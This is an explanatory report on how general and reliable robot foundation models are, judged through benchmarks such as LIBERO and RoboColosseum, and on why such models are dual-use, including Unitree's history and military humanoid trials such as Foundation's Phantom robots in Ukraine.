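*MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), from the Chinese car maker Li Auto, keeps both abilities in the finished model. One expert works out the next step and where to touch the object, and a second uses this to generate the commands together with future images, depth and motion. The model succeeded 99.0% of the time on LIBERO and 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes. On RoboDojo's harder tasks, it scored 17.66 on average.

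## How general and how reliable the robots are

MachEmbodied-U0 does very well on LIBERO and very poorly on RoboDojo because the two benchmarks test different things. Someone who says that a robot can fold laundry may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The robot does a task from its training data | Repeated trials in the training location, with objects in slightly different positions |
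| It does that task in a new place | Trials in rooms, and with objects, that the data does not cover |
| It does a new task | Trials of instructions that the data does not contain, preferably chosen by outsiders |
| It does the task thousands of times without help | A log of hours, attempts, failures and every human intervention |

### What a LIBERO score measures

LIBERO, from 2023, is a set of simulated tasks for one Franka arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Developers usually report results on four groups of ten tasks, which cover spatial layout, objects, goals and longer sequences. They usually run each task 50 times, so the overall score is based on 2,000 attempts.

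Kadam and Parsa list LIBERO scores of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, 97.9% for Qwen-VLA and 98.6% for SimVLA. With 2,000 attempts each, chance alone could explain the gap between the last two. SimVLA reached its score without any general robot training, so LIBERO can no longer show what thousands of hours of robot data add.

A bigger problem is that the test nearly repeats the training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects, scene and success condition are the same in training and testing. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice by eye. A model can score well by memorising movements, so a high score supports only the first of the four claims.

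Zhou and colleagues changed the objects, positions, instructions, tasks and surroundings. When they moved the objects, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero. π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on the goal tasks. When the researchers removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the dressing's usual place. It made almost the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when one instruction combined both tasks.

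*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for four of the models.

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Object layout changed | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 81.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 61.0% |
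| π0 with FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 63.3% |

The two studies' results for π0 seem to conflict. It kept 70% when Fei and colleagues changed the layout but dropped to zero in LIBERO-PRO. This is partly because Fei and colleagues' layout test combines two changes, adding distracting objects and moving the target. The added objects made little difference to several models, including π0, but moving the target hurt them much more.

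A wrist camera helps because it moves with the hand. After the outside camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of trials with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one.

The good results with reworded instructions are misleading. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on the object tasks when the instruction was blank, so it was evidently relying on the scene to choose the object. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the success rate fell almost to zero.

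Newer models are more robust. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one model scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a world-action model scored 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus. It scored 96.2% when the arm started in a new pose but only 60.9% when the camera moved, which matters for robots whose cameras might get bumped or remounted.

Robot models still struggle with new combinations of familiar elements. In *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one element of a LIBERO task at a time, such as the destination or the object to pick up. Average success fell from 94.0% to 39.0% for π0.5, from 97.6% to 14.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 94.6% to 13.0% for GR00T N1.7. The arms often went to the wrong object but could still grasp properly. The researchers added software that located the right object, steered the hand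 close to it and then returned control to the policy. Success rose by up to 57 percentage points, so much of the failure came from choosing the wrong place to act.

Changing the scene can also change how models rank. On RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, *XPolicyLab* lists FastWAM first in clean scenes in August 2026, with a score of 77.8%. In scenes with random variation, FastWAM scored 1.9% and π0.5 scored 46.0%.

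### Blind comparisons on real robots

Simulated tests are easy to repeat, but they leave out much of what goes wrong with real hardware. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads real tests across seven academic institutions that use the same type of Franka arm. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and receives two policies without knowing which they are. The robot tries the task with each policy in turn, from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator then scores each attempt from 0 to 100, picks a winner and explains the choice.

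To turn these verdicts into a ranking, the standard method gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

If policy A's ability is one unit higher than policy B's, A should win 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty, because a task that is too easy or too hard for both policies reveals little about either. In their first study, they made 612 comparisons among seven policies. They also ran every policy on every task to produce a reference ranking. The ranking from the blind comparisons was closer to this reference than the ranking from conventional testing at a single site.

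The top of the ranking was unsettled in mid-2026. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, Spirit, an open VLA from a Chinese start-up, was competing for first place based on few comparisons. DreamZero and other world-action models were also near the top. Some teams that volunteered as evaluators often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, and the leaderboard now marks policies with few results. In June, Pertsch wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (2026) that the organisers had seen some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps against it.

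RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA, provides more recent but indirect evidence. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's. In early December 2026, AMP1 led by succeeding in 86.0% of 3,000 attempts, and the runner-up scored 57.1%. NVIDIA classes both as agentic language models rather than VLAs. π0.5 scored 28.0%, DreamZero 25.7% and GR00T N1.6 7.2%. The reported correlation is between rankings, not success rates, so AMP1's 86% does not predict how often it would succeed on a real arm.

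A ranking also doesn't measure reliability, since a policy can win every comparison by failing less badly than its rivals. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) measured success rates as well. It tested five VLAs and three general language models on real robots between 17 September and 28 October 2026. Its two parts correspond closely to different claims in the first table.

In one part, the VLAs learned from 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded on the same robot and in the same place as the test, and then attempted each task 25 times. π0.5 had an average success rate of 93.6% on a two-armed robot and 84.0% on a Franka arm, while GR00T N1.7 led on a low-cost arm with 82.4%. Even under these matched conditions, success depended heavily on the task. With the Franka, LingBot-VLA 2.0 opened a drawer in every attempt but never put a marker in a holder.

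In the other part, evaluators at 124 sites, including homes, parks and food courts, invented tasks for which the models had no specific training. Over 5,699 blind comparisons, no system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any category, such as picking and placing or using tools. The systems completed 30.7% of attempts at tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of attempts at those rated 9 or 10. The two parts used different tasks, so the gap between 94% and 13% does not measure the effect of training alone. But a company that quotes only success rates on tasks its robots were specifically trained for leaves out most of what a general-purpose robot would have to do.

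The Unitree G1 humanoid did far worse than the arms. Even after 100 demonstrations per task, no policy completed any of the robot's five tasks in any trial. On average, the policies met between 13% and 23% of the criteria for partial progress.

The language models did surprisingly well for models with no robot-specific training. In 901 direct comparisons with VLAs, the language models got further in 394, the VLAs in 265, and the rest were ties. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated ability on the Franka, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on the other two kinds of arm.

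Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, examined Astra more closely on RoboDojo. The model used camera images to choose where the hands should go, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 simulated attempts, a higher rate than any of the 40 policies on the public leaderboard. It had an advantage, however, because its prompt included task descriptions that the other policies had not received.

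Astra's average combines very different results. It succeeded 31% of the time on open-ended tasks, compared with 2% for the best-ranked robot policy, but only 4% of the time on precision tasks, compared with 17% for that policy. Broad understanding evidently does not ensure fine control. Unsafe actions damaged equipment in the researchers' tests on real hardware. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out too late to be included in either study.

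### How errors add up

Most useful jobs consist of many steps, and one failed step can spoil the whole job. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, a job of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would therefore complete a 20-step job only 36% of the time.

Retries can change this a great deal. Suppose that after a failed step, the robot has a probability r of noticing the failure while it can still be put right, and then tries once more. The success rate per step becomes

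p′ = p + (1 − p) · r · p

| Success per step | 20 steps, no retries | One retry, r = 0.5 | One retry, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | Over 99.99% |

Over 20 steps, a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time and notices every mistake does better than one that gets each step right 99% of the time and notices none. But r is often well below 1. A robot cannot retry after smashing a glass, and it may not notice that a task is unfinished. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, one model got a laptop at least nearly closed in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it fully in only seven. Evaluators stopped another model's drawer test after one attempt for safety reasons.

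The formula also assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is reasonable if the gripper slipped by chance, but a robot that has misjudged where the object is will probably make the same mistake again. For example, another attempt would not help the arms in LIBERO-PRO that reached for a memorised location.

Errors also build up within a step, as small mistakes lead the robot into situations unlike those in its training data. Kadam and Parsa note that action chunks reduce this effect. A policy that predicts 50 commands at once makes one decision instead of 50, so it has fewer chances to drift.

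### Working for thousands of cycles

Laboratory tests are usually too short to establish the fourth claim. If a robot succeeds in all 25 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.11)^25 is about 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 successes in a row.

Small failure rates matter in a workplace. A robot that repeats a one-minute job throughout an eight-hour shift makes 480 attempts. At 99% success, someone has to deal with about five failures per shift, and at 99.9%, about one every two shifts.

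The public evidence on long-term work consists mainly of company figures. A robot running Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6 model made espresso for 13 hours, which shows endurance but covers only one day. In November 2025, the American company Agility Robotics announced that its humanoid Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic storage boxes at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. The same month, Figure reported that its robots had loaded over 90,000 metal parts in more than 1,250 hours of operation at a BMW car plant in South Carolina.

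These totals are much larger than those from any laboratory trial, and they show that humanoids can do paid work. Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of dropped items and human interventions. The totals come from narrow jobs in places where the employer controls the lighting, the floor and the shape of the objects, so they are good evidence that a robot can repeat a task but little evidence of whether it could work in an unfamiliar building.

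### Limits outside a factory

Power is an immediate constraint. A humanoid with a 500-watt-hour battery that uses 250 watts to move could work for two hours. Carrying an RTX 4090, the graphics card that runs π0, and running it at its full 450 watts would cut that to about 43 minutes, before counting the extra weight. A factory can schedule battery changes, but a robot in a field or a damaged building may have nowhere to recharge.

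Many developers therefore run the large model on another computer. A good connection adds little delay: Black and colleagues measured 73 milliseconds per prediction for π0 on the robot's own computer and 86 over Wi-Fi. Losing the connection is more serious. One π0 chunk covers a second of movement, so a robot that depends on a remote model runs out of commands within about a second. A whole-body controller on board can keep a humanoid upright, but one that has no camera input, such as SONIC, cannot steer around obstacles.

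Splitting the model can help with delays. Kadam and Parsa describe AsyncVLA, a navigation system that runs a large model on a remote computer and a small one on the robot. The small model adjusts the plan to what the camera currently shows, and the system tolerates delays of up to six seconds. Among pedestrians, it reached its goal without a collision in only 85% of trials. Handling objects, which AsyncVLA does not do, requires more up-to-date information than navigation.

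Falls are a greater danger outdoors, where the ground may be loose or sloping and mud or ice may be more slippery than anything in the controller's simulated training. When a 35-kilogram humanoid falls from standing, its centre of mass drops roughly 0.7 metres, releasing about 240 joules. A 12-kilogram weight dropped from two metres releases about the same energy, which can injure a bystander or break the robot's hand. Researchers can hang a robot from a safety frame, as Liu and colleagues did, but a robot at work has no such protection.

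Dust and water can enter at every joint. Manufacturers rate protection with an IP code, in which the first digit covers dust and the second water. IP67 means that no dust gets in and that the machine survives brief immersion in up to a metre of water. Tighter seals can trap heat, and Liu and colleagues already had problems with overheating joints indoors. Dirt on a lens impairs the robot before any motor fails. In Fei and colleagues' tests, blur and similar image faults cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1% to 76.7%.

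Wet surfaces also demand stronger hands. When two fingers hold an object of mass m by friction alone, each has to press with a force of at least

F = m · g / (2μ)

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a 5-kilogram toolbox, this is 49 newtons per finger if μ is 0.5. If water lowers μ to 0.2, the force rises to about 123 newtons, roughly the weight of 12.5 kilograms. Stronger motors can supply it, but they usually add weight at the end of the arm, where it does most to upset a humanoid's balance.

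## Why a general robot model is dual-use

A robot that can carry a 5-kilogram toolbox up a wet staircase can also carry 5 kilograms of ammunition, without any change to its model. This is the simplest reason to call robot foundation models dual-use. The term's legal meaning is broader than most people would expect.

### What "dual-use" means

The European Union's export regulation, *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021), defines dual-use items as those, including software, that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". According to Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force*, the definition also covers items that could help someone develop, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

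The word "can" makes the definition depend on an item's possible uses, whatever its maker intended. A company that sells robots only to laundries may still be making a dual-use item. The definition also includes software, so it covers a model's weights as well as the robot they control.

A general robot model is normally neither military technology nor a weapon. Military technology is made or altered for an army. The European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) refers exporters to a separate military list for goods "designed or modified for military use". Some weapons are not military technology in that sense. For example, the smooth-bore gun entry in the military list of the Council of the EU leaves out hunting and sporting guns, provided they are not fully automatic or specially designed for military use. Military technology also includes things that are not weapons, such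 as an army's armoured ambulance.

Read literally, the definition also covers trucks, boots and potatoes, so the law uses lists to narrow what it controls. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, listed items need an export licence, and unlisted ones need it only in certain cases, such as when the buyer intends them for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The lists are still broad. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that dual-use controls apply to many harmless transfers, including software for self-driving cars.

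A narrower test is whether progress in the civilian product gives armies an ability they lack or makes an existing one much cheaper. A better delivery truck changes little, because armies have had trucks for a century. A robot model that lets a machine climb stairs, open the door at the top and bring something back could change a good deal. The test is a matter of degree, and its result can change over time, since a truck would have passed it in 1910.

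The case that robot foundation models pass it today rests on five premises:

1. The model learns skills, such as opening doors, climbing stairs and carrying loads, instead of whole jobs.
2. Moving a skill to a new body or setting takes little extra data.
3. Models, code and robots are openly available.
4. Armies need those skills in places built for people.
5. Civilian sales pay for, and improve, what armies later use.

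If all five premises hold, armies will gain useful abilities from civilian research without having to commission it. The premises about openness and sales are less essential than the others, because a secret model with no civilian customers could still be dual-use. However, fewer armies would have it, and they would pay more for it.

### Skills instead of jobs

A robot policy's inputs don't show who employs the robot or why a door has to be open. *Robot dog can climb stairs, navigate a forest and bound over logs* (Hughes-Castleberry, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that researchers trained by reinforcement learning to adapt to different surroundings, using two gaits it had already learned. A mountain rescue team and an infantry patrol could both use a robot that moves like that.

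One can object that many models have not really learned skills. In LIBERO-PRO, simulated arms reached for a bottle of salad dressing that the researchers had removed. A model that has memorised the doors of one building has learned something closer to a single job than a skill, and would be useless to an army entering a different building.

Many current models are unreliable in unfamiliar settings, which matters as much to civilian customers as to military ones. A policy too brittle for a bunker is probably too brittle for an unfamiliar kitchen, and developers are working hard to make robots reliable in homes they have never entered. That work is likely to make robots more reliable in military buildings too.

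The case that a general robot model is dual-use is much stronger for movement than for handling objects. With the SONIC controller, a Unitree G1 humanoid completed almost every motion it was tested on, but no policy in RoboColosseum completed any of the tasks for the same robot. An army that adopted this technology now would get a robot that moves well but handles objects badly.

### Moving a skill to a new setting

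There is evidence that skills transfer easily between robots, but it comes from mild conditions. In the π0.7 and DreamZero transfer tests, the robots worked indoors on ordinary objects.

Nobody has published thousands of hours of data from robots working in smoke, mud and rubble, and simulation is a poor substitute. Stanford University warns that simulations often miss the unpredictability of physical surroundings and favour situations their builders have prepared them for. Unlike household robots, robots in war also face an opponent. Researchers who move a bowl to test a policy don't choose the new position to make the policy fail, but an enemy who knew that moving the bowl caused failures would move it every time.

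This is the most serious weakness in the argument when it is applied to combat, but it matters less for other military work, most of which happens away from the fighting. Sankaet Pathak runs Foundation, an American company that makes humanoids for industry and defence. In an interview with Asplund, *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, he said he had at first wanted to work only for the military. But the US Department of Defense wanted the robots for maintenance and logistics, at least initially. Factories needed the same things, so the company decided to serve both and called itself dual-use. Pathak has robots to sell to both markets, but his account of what the military asked for is plausible, and it runs counter to his own first plan.

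Armies can also record their own data. Pathak recommends having a person take over when the robot makes a mistake and training the model on the correction, much as π∗0.6's developers did. An army could do this in its own depots and workshops, where the robot would work with the actual shelves and vehicles. But Pathak thought that collecting enough real-world data for a general model would probably take a decade, even with robots at work in factories.

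A modest amount of extra data may well be enough to adapt a general robot model to work in a military warehouse, but no public experiment supports the same claim for a contested street.

### Open models, code and robots

Developers of military robots can also use open models such as OpenVLA. Pathak told Asplund that Meta's open Llama model, with some further training, was good enough to turn a request into a list of steps, so Foundation could spend most of its effort on other work. He saw nothing good available for the layer that produces the movements, and Foundation was building that layer itself.

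His second remark points to the main objection, which is that the best systems are often closed. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which did well in the RoboColosseum tests, are both closed. Downloading a model also doesn't provide the engineers, computers and recordings needed to make it work on a particular robot.

Publishing a robot model openly makes the most difference to actors with moderate resources, such as a medium-sized state with competent engineers but no leading AI laboratory. For them, a model a year or two behind the best may be good enough. A small armed group would struggle to use an open model, and a great power could build or buy a better one. Publication is also hard to reverse, because a developer who withdraws a model cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

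### Places built for people

The usual commercial argument for humanoids also applies to armies, because soldiers work in buildings, ships and vehicles with stairs, ladders, hatches and handles. Pathak adds that a wheeled machine loses time in confined spaces whenever it has to turn.

Stanford University, however, argues that other kinds of robot do many of a humanoid's possible jobs more effectively. It reports average humanoid prices as high as $200,000 in 2024 and lists short battery life among the remaining obstacles. The military robots it describes are mostly drones, boats and ground vehicles. Thorbecke (2025), in *How China Trains Your Robot Dog*, argues that four-legged robots are steadier and more agile than humanoids, and therefore better suited to real work.

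According to The Star's *China's robotic dog can shoot like a pro* (2024), Boston Dynamics developed a giant four-legged robot for the US military about a decade ago, but it was too noisy, among other drawbacks, and never got past the experimental stage. The same article gives a reason to try legged robots again, which is that a robot in a damaged city may have to climb and leap, and wheels and tracks cannot do that. Legs need only separate footholds, so they can cross gaps in the continuous surface that wheels require.

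Advocates of wheels and advocates of legs are probably both right, but about different terrain. Wheels suit roads, open ground and warehouse floors, which account for most of the distance that military supplies travel. Legs are useful for the last part of the journey, up a staircase or across rubble. The US Army has not settled the matter. It ran a competition to explore uses for humanoids, as *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots* (Terrill, 2026) reported in October.

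The objection to military humanoids applies much less to the models, because an army that never wants a robot with legs may still want software that can open a door. π0 controls arms on a wheeled base, and a general model could in principle control the arm of a tracked vehicle.

### What civilian sales pay for

Civilian demand is already far larger than military demand. According to the Reuters investigation *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026), China's Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots and 5,500 humanoids in 2025, while Ghost Robotics, an American company that sells mainly to military and government customers, has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 robot dogs in total.

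The Vision 60 costs more than $165,000, about a hundred times as much as Unitree's Go2, which starts at $1,600. That ratio exaggerates the effect of mass production, because Ghost builds the Vision 60 for harsh conditions and the Go2 is a much simpler product. Unitree's B series is a closer match, and the company lists it for less than $100,000 in the United States.

Production volume matters most for parts. *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cheung, 2025) cites an estimate that each Tesla Optimus humanoid needs about 4.5 kilograms of high-performance magnets for its motors. Ten million of them would need 45,000 tonnes, about 70% of China's 2022 output of that grade. No army is likely to order ten million humanoids, so only civilian buyers could pay for factories on that scale.

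Customers can supply data as well as money. Unitree has opened a platform where students learn to operate the Go2 and help train it, and ThePrint points out that this gives the company valuable training data.

Some military buyers already want civilian robots. The Wire China found that the US Army had set aside more than $60,000 for four Unitree robot dogs since 2023. In a waiver for one of these purchases, the Army explained that the robot had "very different movement capabilities" from others on the market, which made it useful for research. Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, the armed forces draw on commercial technology. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Humanoid Robots* (2024) concludes that this blurs the line between commercial and military products.

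But armies need features that civilian customers do not ask for. A shop-floor robot does not have to survive immersion, resist jamming or avoid parts from a rival country. Adding these features later costs money, and the price of the Vision 60 suggests how much. Civilian sales therefore cover little of the cost of a finished military robot.

Even a company that sells robots mostly to governments depends on a parts industry that civilian products built and still help pay for. Ghost Robotics moved its motor supply from China to South Korea two years ago, but its founder, Gavin Kenneally, told Martina that it still struggles to replace Chinese magnets and some metal components.

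### From a US Army programme to Unitree's robot dogs

In Martina's investigation, a former US defence technology official and three researchers told Reuters that Unitree had based the designs of its most successful robot dogs on work that the US military had funded.

Between 2010 and 2020, the US Army paid for a research programme called the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance. Its members included the University of Pennsylvania, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Boston Dynamics and General Dynamics Land Systems, which makes the Abrams tank.

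The main advance was in the legs. In 2016, Kenneally and other researchers at Pennsylvania got rid of heavy central gearboxes and put the motors in the legs. Gears multiply a motor's force, but their friction masks the push of the ground against the foot. With less gearing, a robot can sense the ground through its motors and respond faster. The team built on earlier work at MIT, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had funded. In 2019, the MIT laboratory presented Mini Cheetah, a stronger robot with a similar design that could do backflips.

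The Mini Cheetah researchers published their findings, as scientists normally do. Ben Katz, who helped develop the robot, described its actuators, the units that drive the joints, in his master's thesis. Within six months, he found Chinese companies selling copies of them on AliExpress.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had been following this research for years. His 2016 master's thesis at Shanghai University cited the MIT work and Kenneally's Army-funded paper. It listed defence among the possible applications, along with security, family and education.

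People disagree about how much Unitree copied. Katz says the dimensions of Unitree's Go series match Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Joao Ramos, who worked at the same laboratory, says Unitree copied the shape, structure and design, but he fully credits the company with the engineering that made mass production possible. Unitree states that it developed its motors, reducers and controllers independently. These accounts are partly compatible, since a company can engineer its own motor using a published principle. Martina found nothing underhanded in what Unitree did.

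Some of the sources have a personal stake in this account. Kenneally competes with Unitree, and Jaret Riddick used to oversee the programme for the Army and says it started the American industry. Katz seems to have less to gain. He chose not to manufacture his actuators because he expected no market for them, and he thinks cheap Chinese versions have helped the whole field.

The designs then returned to military use. Chinese state television has shown Go2 robots alongside troops and a modified Unitree B1 firing a mounted assault rifle. In September 2023, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Go1 during an exercise and fired it remotely. Unitree says its products are for civilian use. Kharon, a company that researches business and security risks, found procurement records of Unitree selling technology to universities that have supplied the Chinese military. Such sales may be one way the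 robots reached troops, but they do not establish how any particular robot did.

The Army's money is only loosely linked to the robot that carried the rifle. That robot was a B1, but Katz's millimetre comparison concerns the small Go series. The B1 shares a general approach to building legs with the American research, which is a much weaker link than a copied body. Nobody can say whether Unitree would have built a similar machine without the Army programme, perhaps a few years later.

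For hardware, the case still supports the arguments about openness and sales. A published design became a cheap product within a few years, large civilian sales followed, and two rival armies experimented with the result. The case also complicates the usual account of militaries adopting civilian technology, because this technology began as military research before it became a civilian product.

Unitree's robot dogs offer almost no evidence about learned models, because what the company is supposed to have borrowed was motors, actuators and a body shape. A motor produces the same torque for any owner, whereas a policy works well only where conditions resemble its training. However, weights can be copied by downloading them, while copying a motor design takes a factory. Learned models could therefore spread faster than robot dogs did but work less well for their new users.

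Equivalent evidence for models would trace a particular set of weights from a civilian developer to a military robot and show that the robot could then do something new. The nearest example so far is a Chinese military vehicle built by the state-owned company Norinco. Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* (2025) reports that the vehicle runs on DeepSeek's AI and performs combat-support work autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. This shows a commercial company's civilian AI entering military service, but it is weak evidence about models that control limbs, because DeepSeek is best known for language models.

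### Four cases

Stanford University includes casualty evacuation among the military uses of robots because it reduces the risk to medics. Firefighters and mountain rescuers also have to get injured people out of danger, and a hospital robot that lifts patients needs some of the same skills. The capability is plainly dual-use, and its military use can save lives. Today's small humanoids are far from able to do this. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave the G1's carrying capacity as 2 to 3 kilograms, while a wounded soldier with equipment can weigh 100 kilograms. A low tracked vehicle with a stretcher is more realistic, and a general model might help it find a way through rubble, although someone would still have to lift the casualty onto it.

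Police and army engineers face much the same problem in bomb disposal, and European law reflects the overlap. The Council of the EU exempts guns specially designed to disrupt improvised bombs from its military entry on smooth-bore weapons, and refers readers to another military entry and the dual-use list. A general model could take over the routine parts of the job, such as driving up to a car and opening its door. Current models are poorly suited to the delicate parts, because errors add up over a long job and a mistake beside a bomb may leave no chance to retry. People will probably continue to control those steps remotely.

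Of the four cases, carrying ammunition fits the argument best. A policy that lifts closed boxes responds to their size, weight and handles, not to their contents. An ammunition depot needs much the same movements as the civilian warehouse where Agility's Digit works, usually with heavier loads, so a developer could not remove the military use without also removing the warehouse work. A planner could refuse any instruction that mentions ammunition, but most instructions to carry a box need not mention its contents. A rule that covered only weapons would miss this robot, even though it contributes directly to the fighting.

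*China's Military Is Developing Robotic War Dogs* (Muir, 2025) describes the rifle-carrying robot dogs that China showed training in Cambodia as remote-controlled. An armed robot dog is a weapon, and its body may well be a dual-use product. But because a person steers it, it needs only enough control software to stay on its feet, not a robot foundation model. Videos of armed robot dogs are therefore good evidence that armies are interested in civilian robot hardware, but they provide little evidence about whether general models are dual-use.

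A general model would matter more if the operator lost contact with the robot. Stanford University reports that heavy jamming on modern battlefields interferes with remote control, which gives armies a reason to put more autonomy on board. A simpler option is to control the robot through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it. Jamming does not affect the cable, so a person can keep control and the robot still needs no general model.

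## What armies and border forces have bought, tested and planned

A remote operator also controls at least some of the humanoids that armies and their suppliers have shown in public. For most of the others, the makers have not disclosed what controls their movements. News stories use "deployed" for anything from a handful of prototypes to a robot at the front, so this section sorts the cases by how far each has progressed.

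In the table below, research means studies and development work. A tender is a request for offers, and a purchase is a signed contract for robots or for putting them to use. In a trial, the military tests a robot in the kind of place where it would work. In a demonstration, the maker or the army picks the tasks and shows an audience the robot doing them. Deployment means that a unit relies on the robot for regular work.

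| Case | Stage | What controls the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's $24 million contract with the Pentagon | Research | Undisclosed |
| Foundation's two Phantom humanoids in Ukraine | Trial | Undisclosed |
| US Army competition for military humanoids | Demonstration | AI combined with human control, in the one complete robot that won |
| US Air Force award to add Digit to an inspection fleet | Purchase | A learned whole-body controller; the rest is undisclosed |
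| US Air Force request for humanoids that fall safely | Tender | No robot yet |
| Humanoid patrols on the US border | None, only a company presentation | No robot yet |
| Chinese study of six robots clearing a building | Research | No real robots |
| Chinese military requests for humanoids and training data | Tender | Undisclosed |
| Norinco's Fuxi | Demonstration | Teleoperated, at least in part |
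| AVIC's Fengxing-001 | Demonstration | Undisclosed |
| The humanoid soldier on Chinese state television | Demonstration | Teleoperated, at least in part |

No humanoid in the table has been deployed. No army or company has disclosed that any of these robots uses a general learned policy for its military work, though several probably rely on learned whole-body controllers to stay upright.

### Two humanoids in Ukraine

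Foundation has the largest contract in the table, a $24 million deal with the Pentagon to develop humanoids for war, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tangermann (2026) in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*. Its robot, the Phantom MK1, can carry up to 80 pounds (36 kilograms). Sankaet Pathak, the chief executive, says Foundation has rolled out about ten robots, some with the Air Force. Tangermann doesn't say what the Air Force robots do, so their use could be anything from development work to a serious trial.

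Two Phantoms went to Ukraine earlier in 2026. They seem to be the first humanoids sent to an active war, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*. Wilkins describes their work as some kind of reconnaissance, and doubts that Foundation lets such expensive machines move around without close supervision. Pathak says the robots have helped to move large objects. Both may be right, but neither account includes hours worked, falls or human interventions. Wilkins calls this a deployment, but "trial" is more accurate because two robots are too few for a unit to depend on.

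Other ground robots regularly carry supplies and retrieve casualties in the war, Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reports. A Phantom could do only part of that work. To carry a 100-kilogram casualty, three Phantoms would have to lift together, each close to its limit, and walk in step over broken ground.

Pathak wants humanoids to fight as well as carry things. He told the Wall Street Journal that they could walk into a building and go straight to the target, as an alternative to bombing the building. In a 2025 interview, he argued that the first robot through the door has to be deadly, because enemies will not show themselves to a harmless one. He also suggested that if the United States could show 100,000 working robots, many wars would end before they started. Foundation has about ten robots, and selling 100,000 humanoids at Unitree's 2025 rate would take about 18 years.

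A robot that enters a building and finds one person in one room could spare everyone else inside, but only if it can climb the stairs, open the doors and tell a fighter from a resident while under fire. That would be hard for current models, which still have trouble with unfamiliar drawers. Tangermann thinks the Phantom does not seem likely to be ready any time soon to hold a gun or to run into open fire on its own. The work Foundation has reported from Ukraine is much closer to the maintenance and logistics that Pathak says the Department of Defense originally asked him for.

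Foundation has not disclosed how the two robots in Ukraine choose their movements. Tangermann reports that the company uses AI and reinforcement learning to teach its robots new tasks. In EY's *Humanoid robots going to war?*, a visitor to the company's San Francisco premises describes using a virtual-reality headset to teleoperate a Phantom, making it walk and punch. The company can evidently combine learned control with teleoperation, and near a front line a human operator would be the safer choice as long as the connection holds.

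### The US Army's competition

In August 2025, the US Army opened a competition called xTechHumanoid. It aimed to find and speed up the development of prototype "militarized humanoids" that could work alongside soldiers, according to Hepburn (2025), in *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*. The roles the Army had in mind include reconnaissance, clearing obstacles, handling hazardous materials, and attack and defence in cities, according to Baptista.

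The prizes were modest, totaling at most $490,000. Up to ten finalists would receive $25,000 each. Further prizes after the final were $75,000 each for up to two complete humanoids and $30,000 each for up to three subsystems, such as sensors or power supplies. The Army also set aside up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts, about a twentieth of the value of Foundation's deal.

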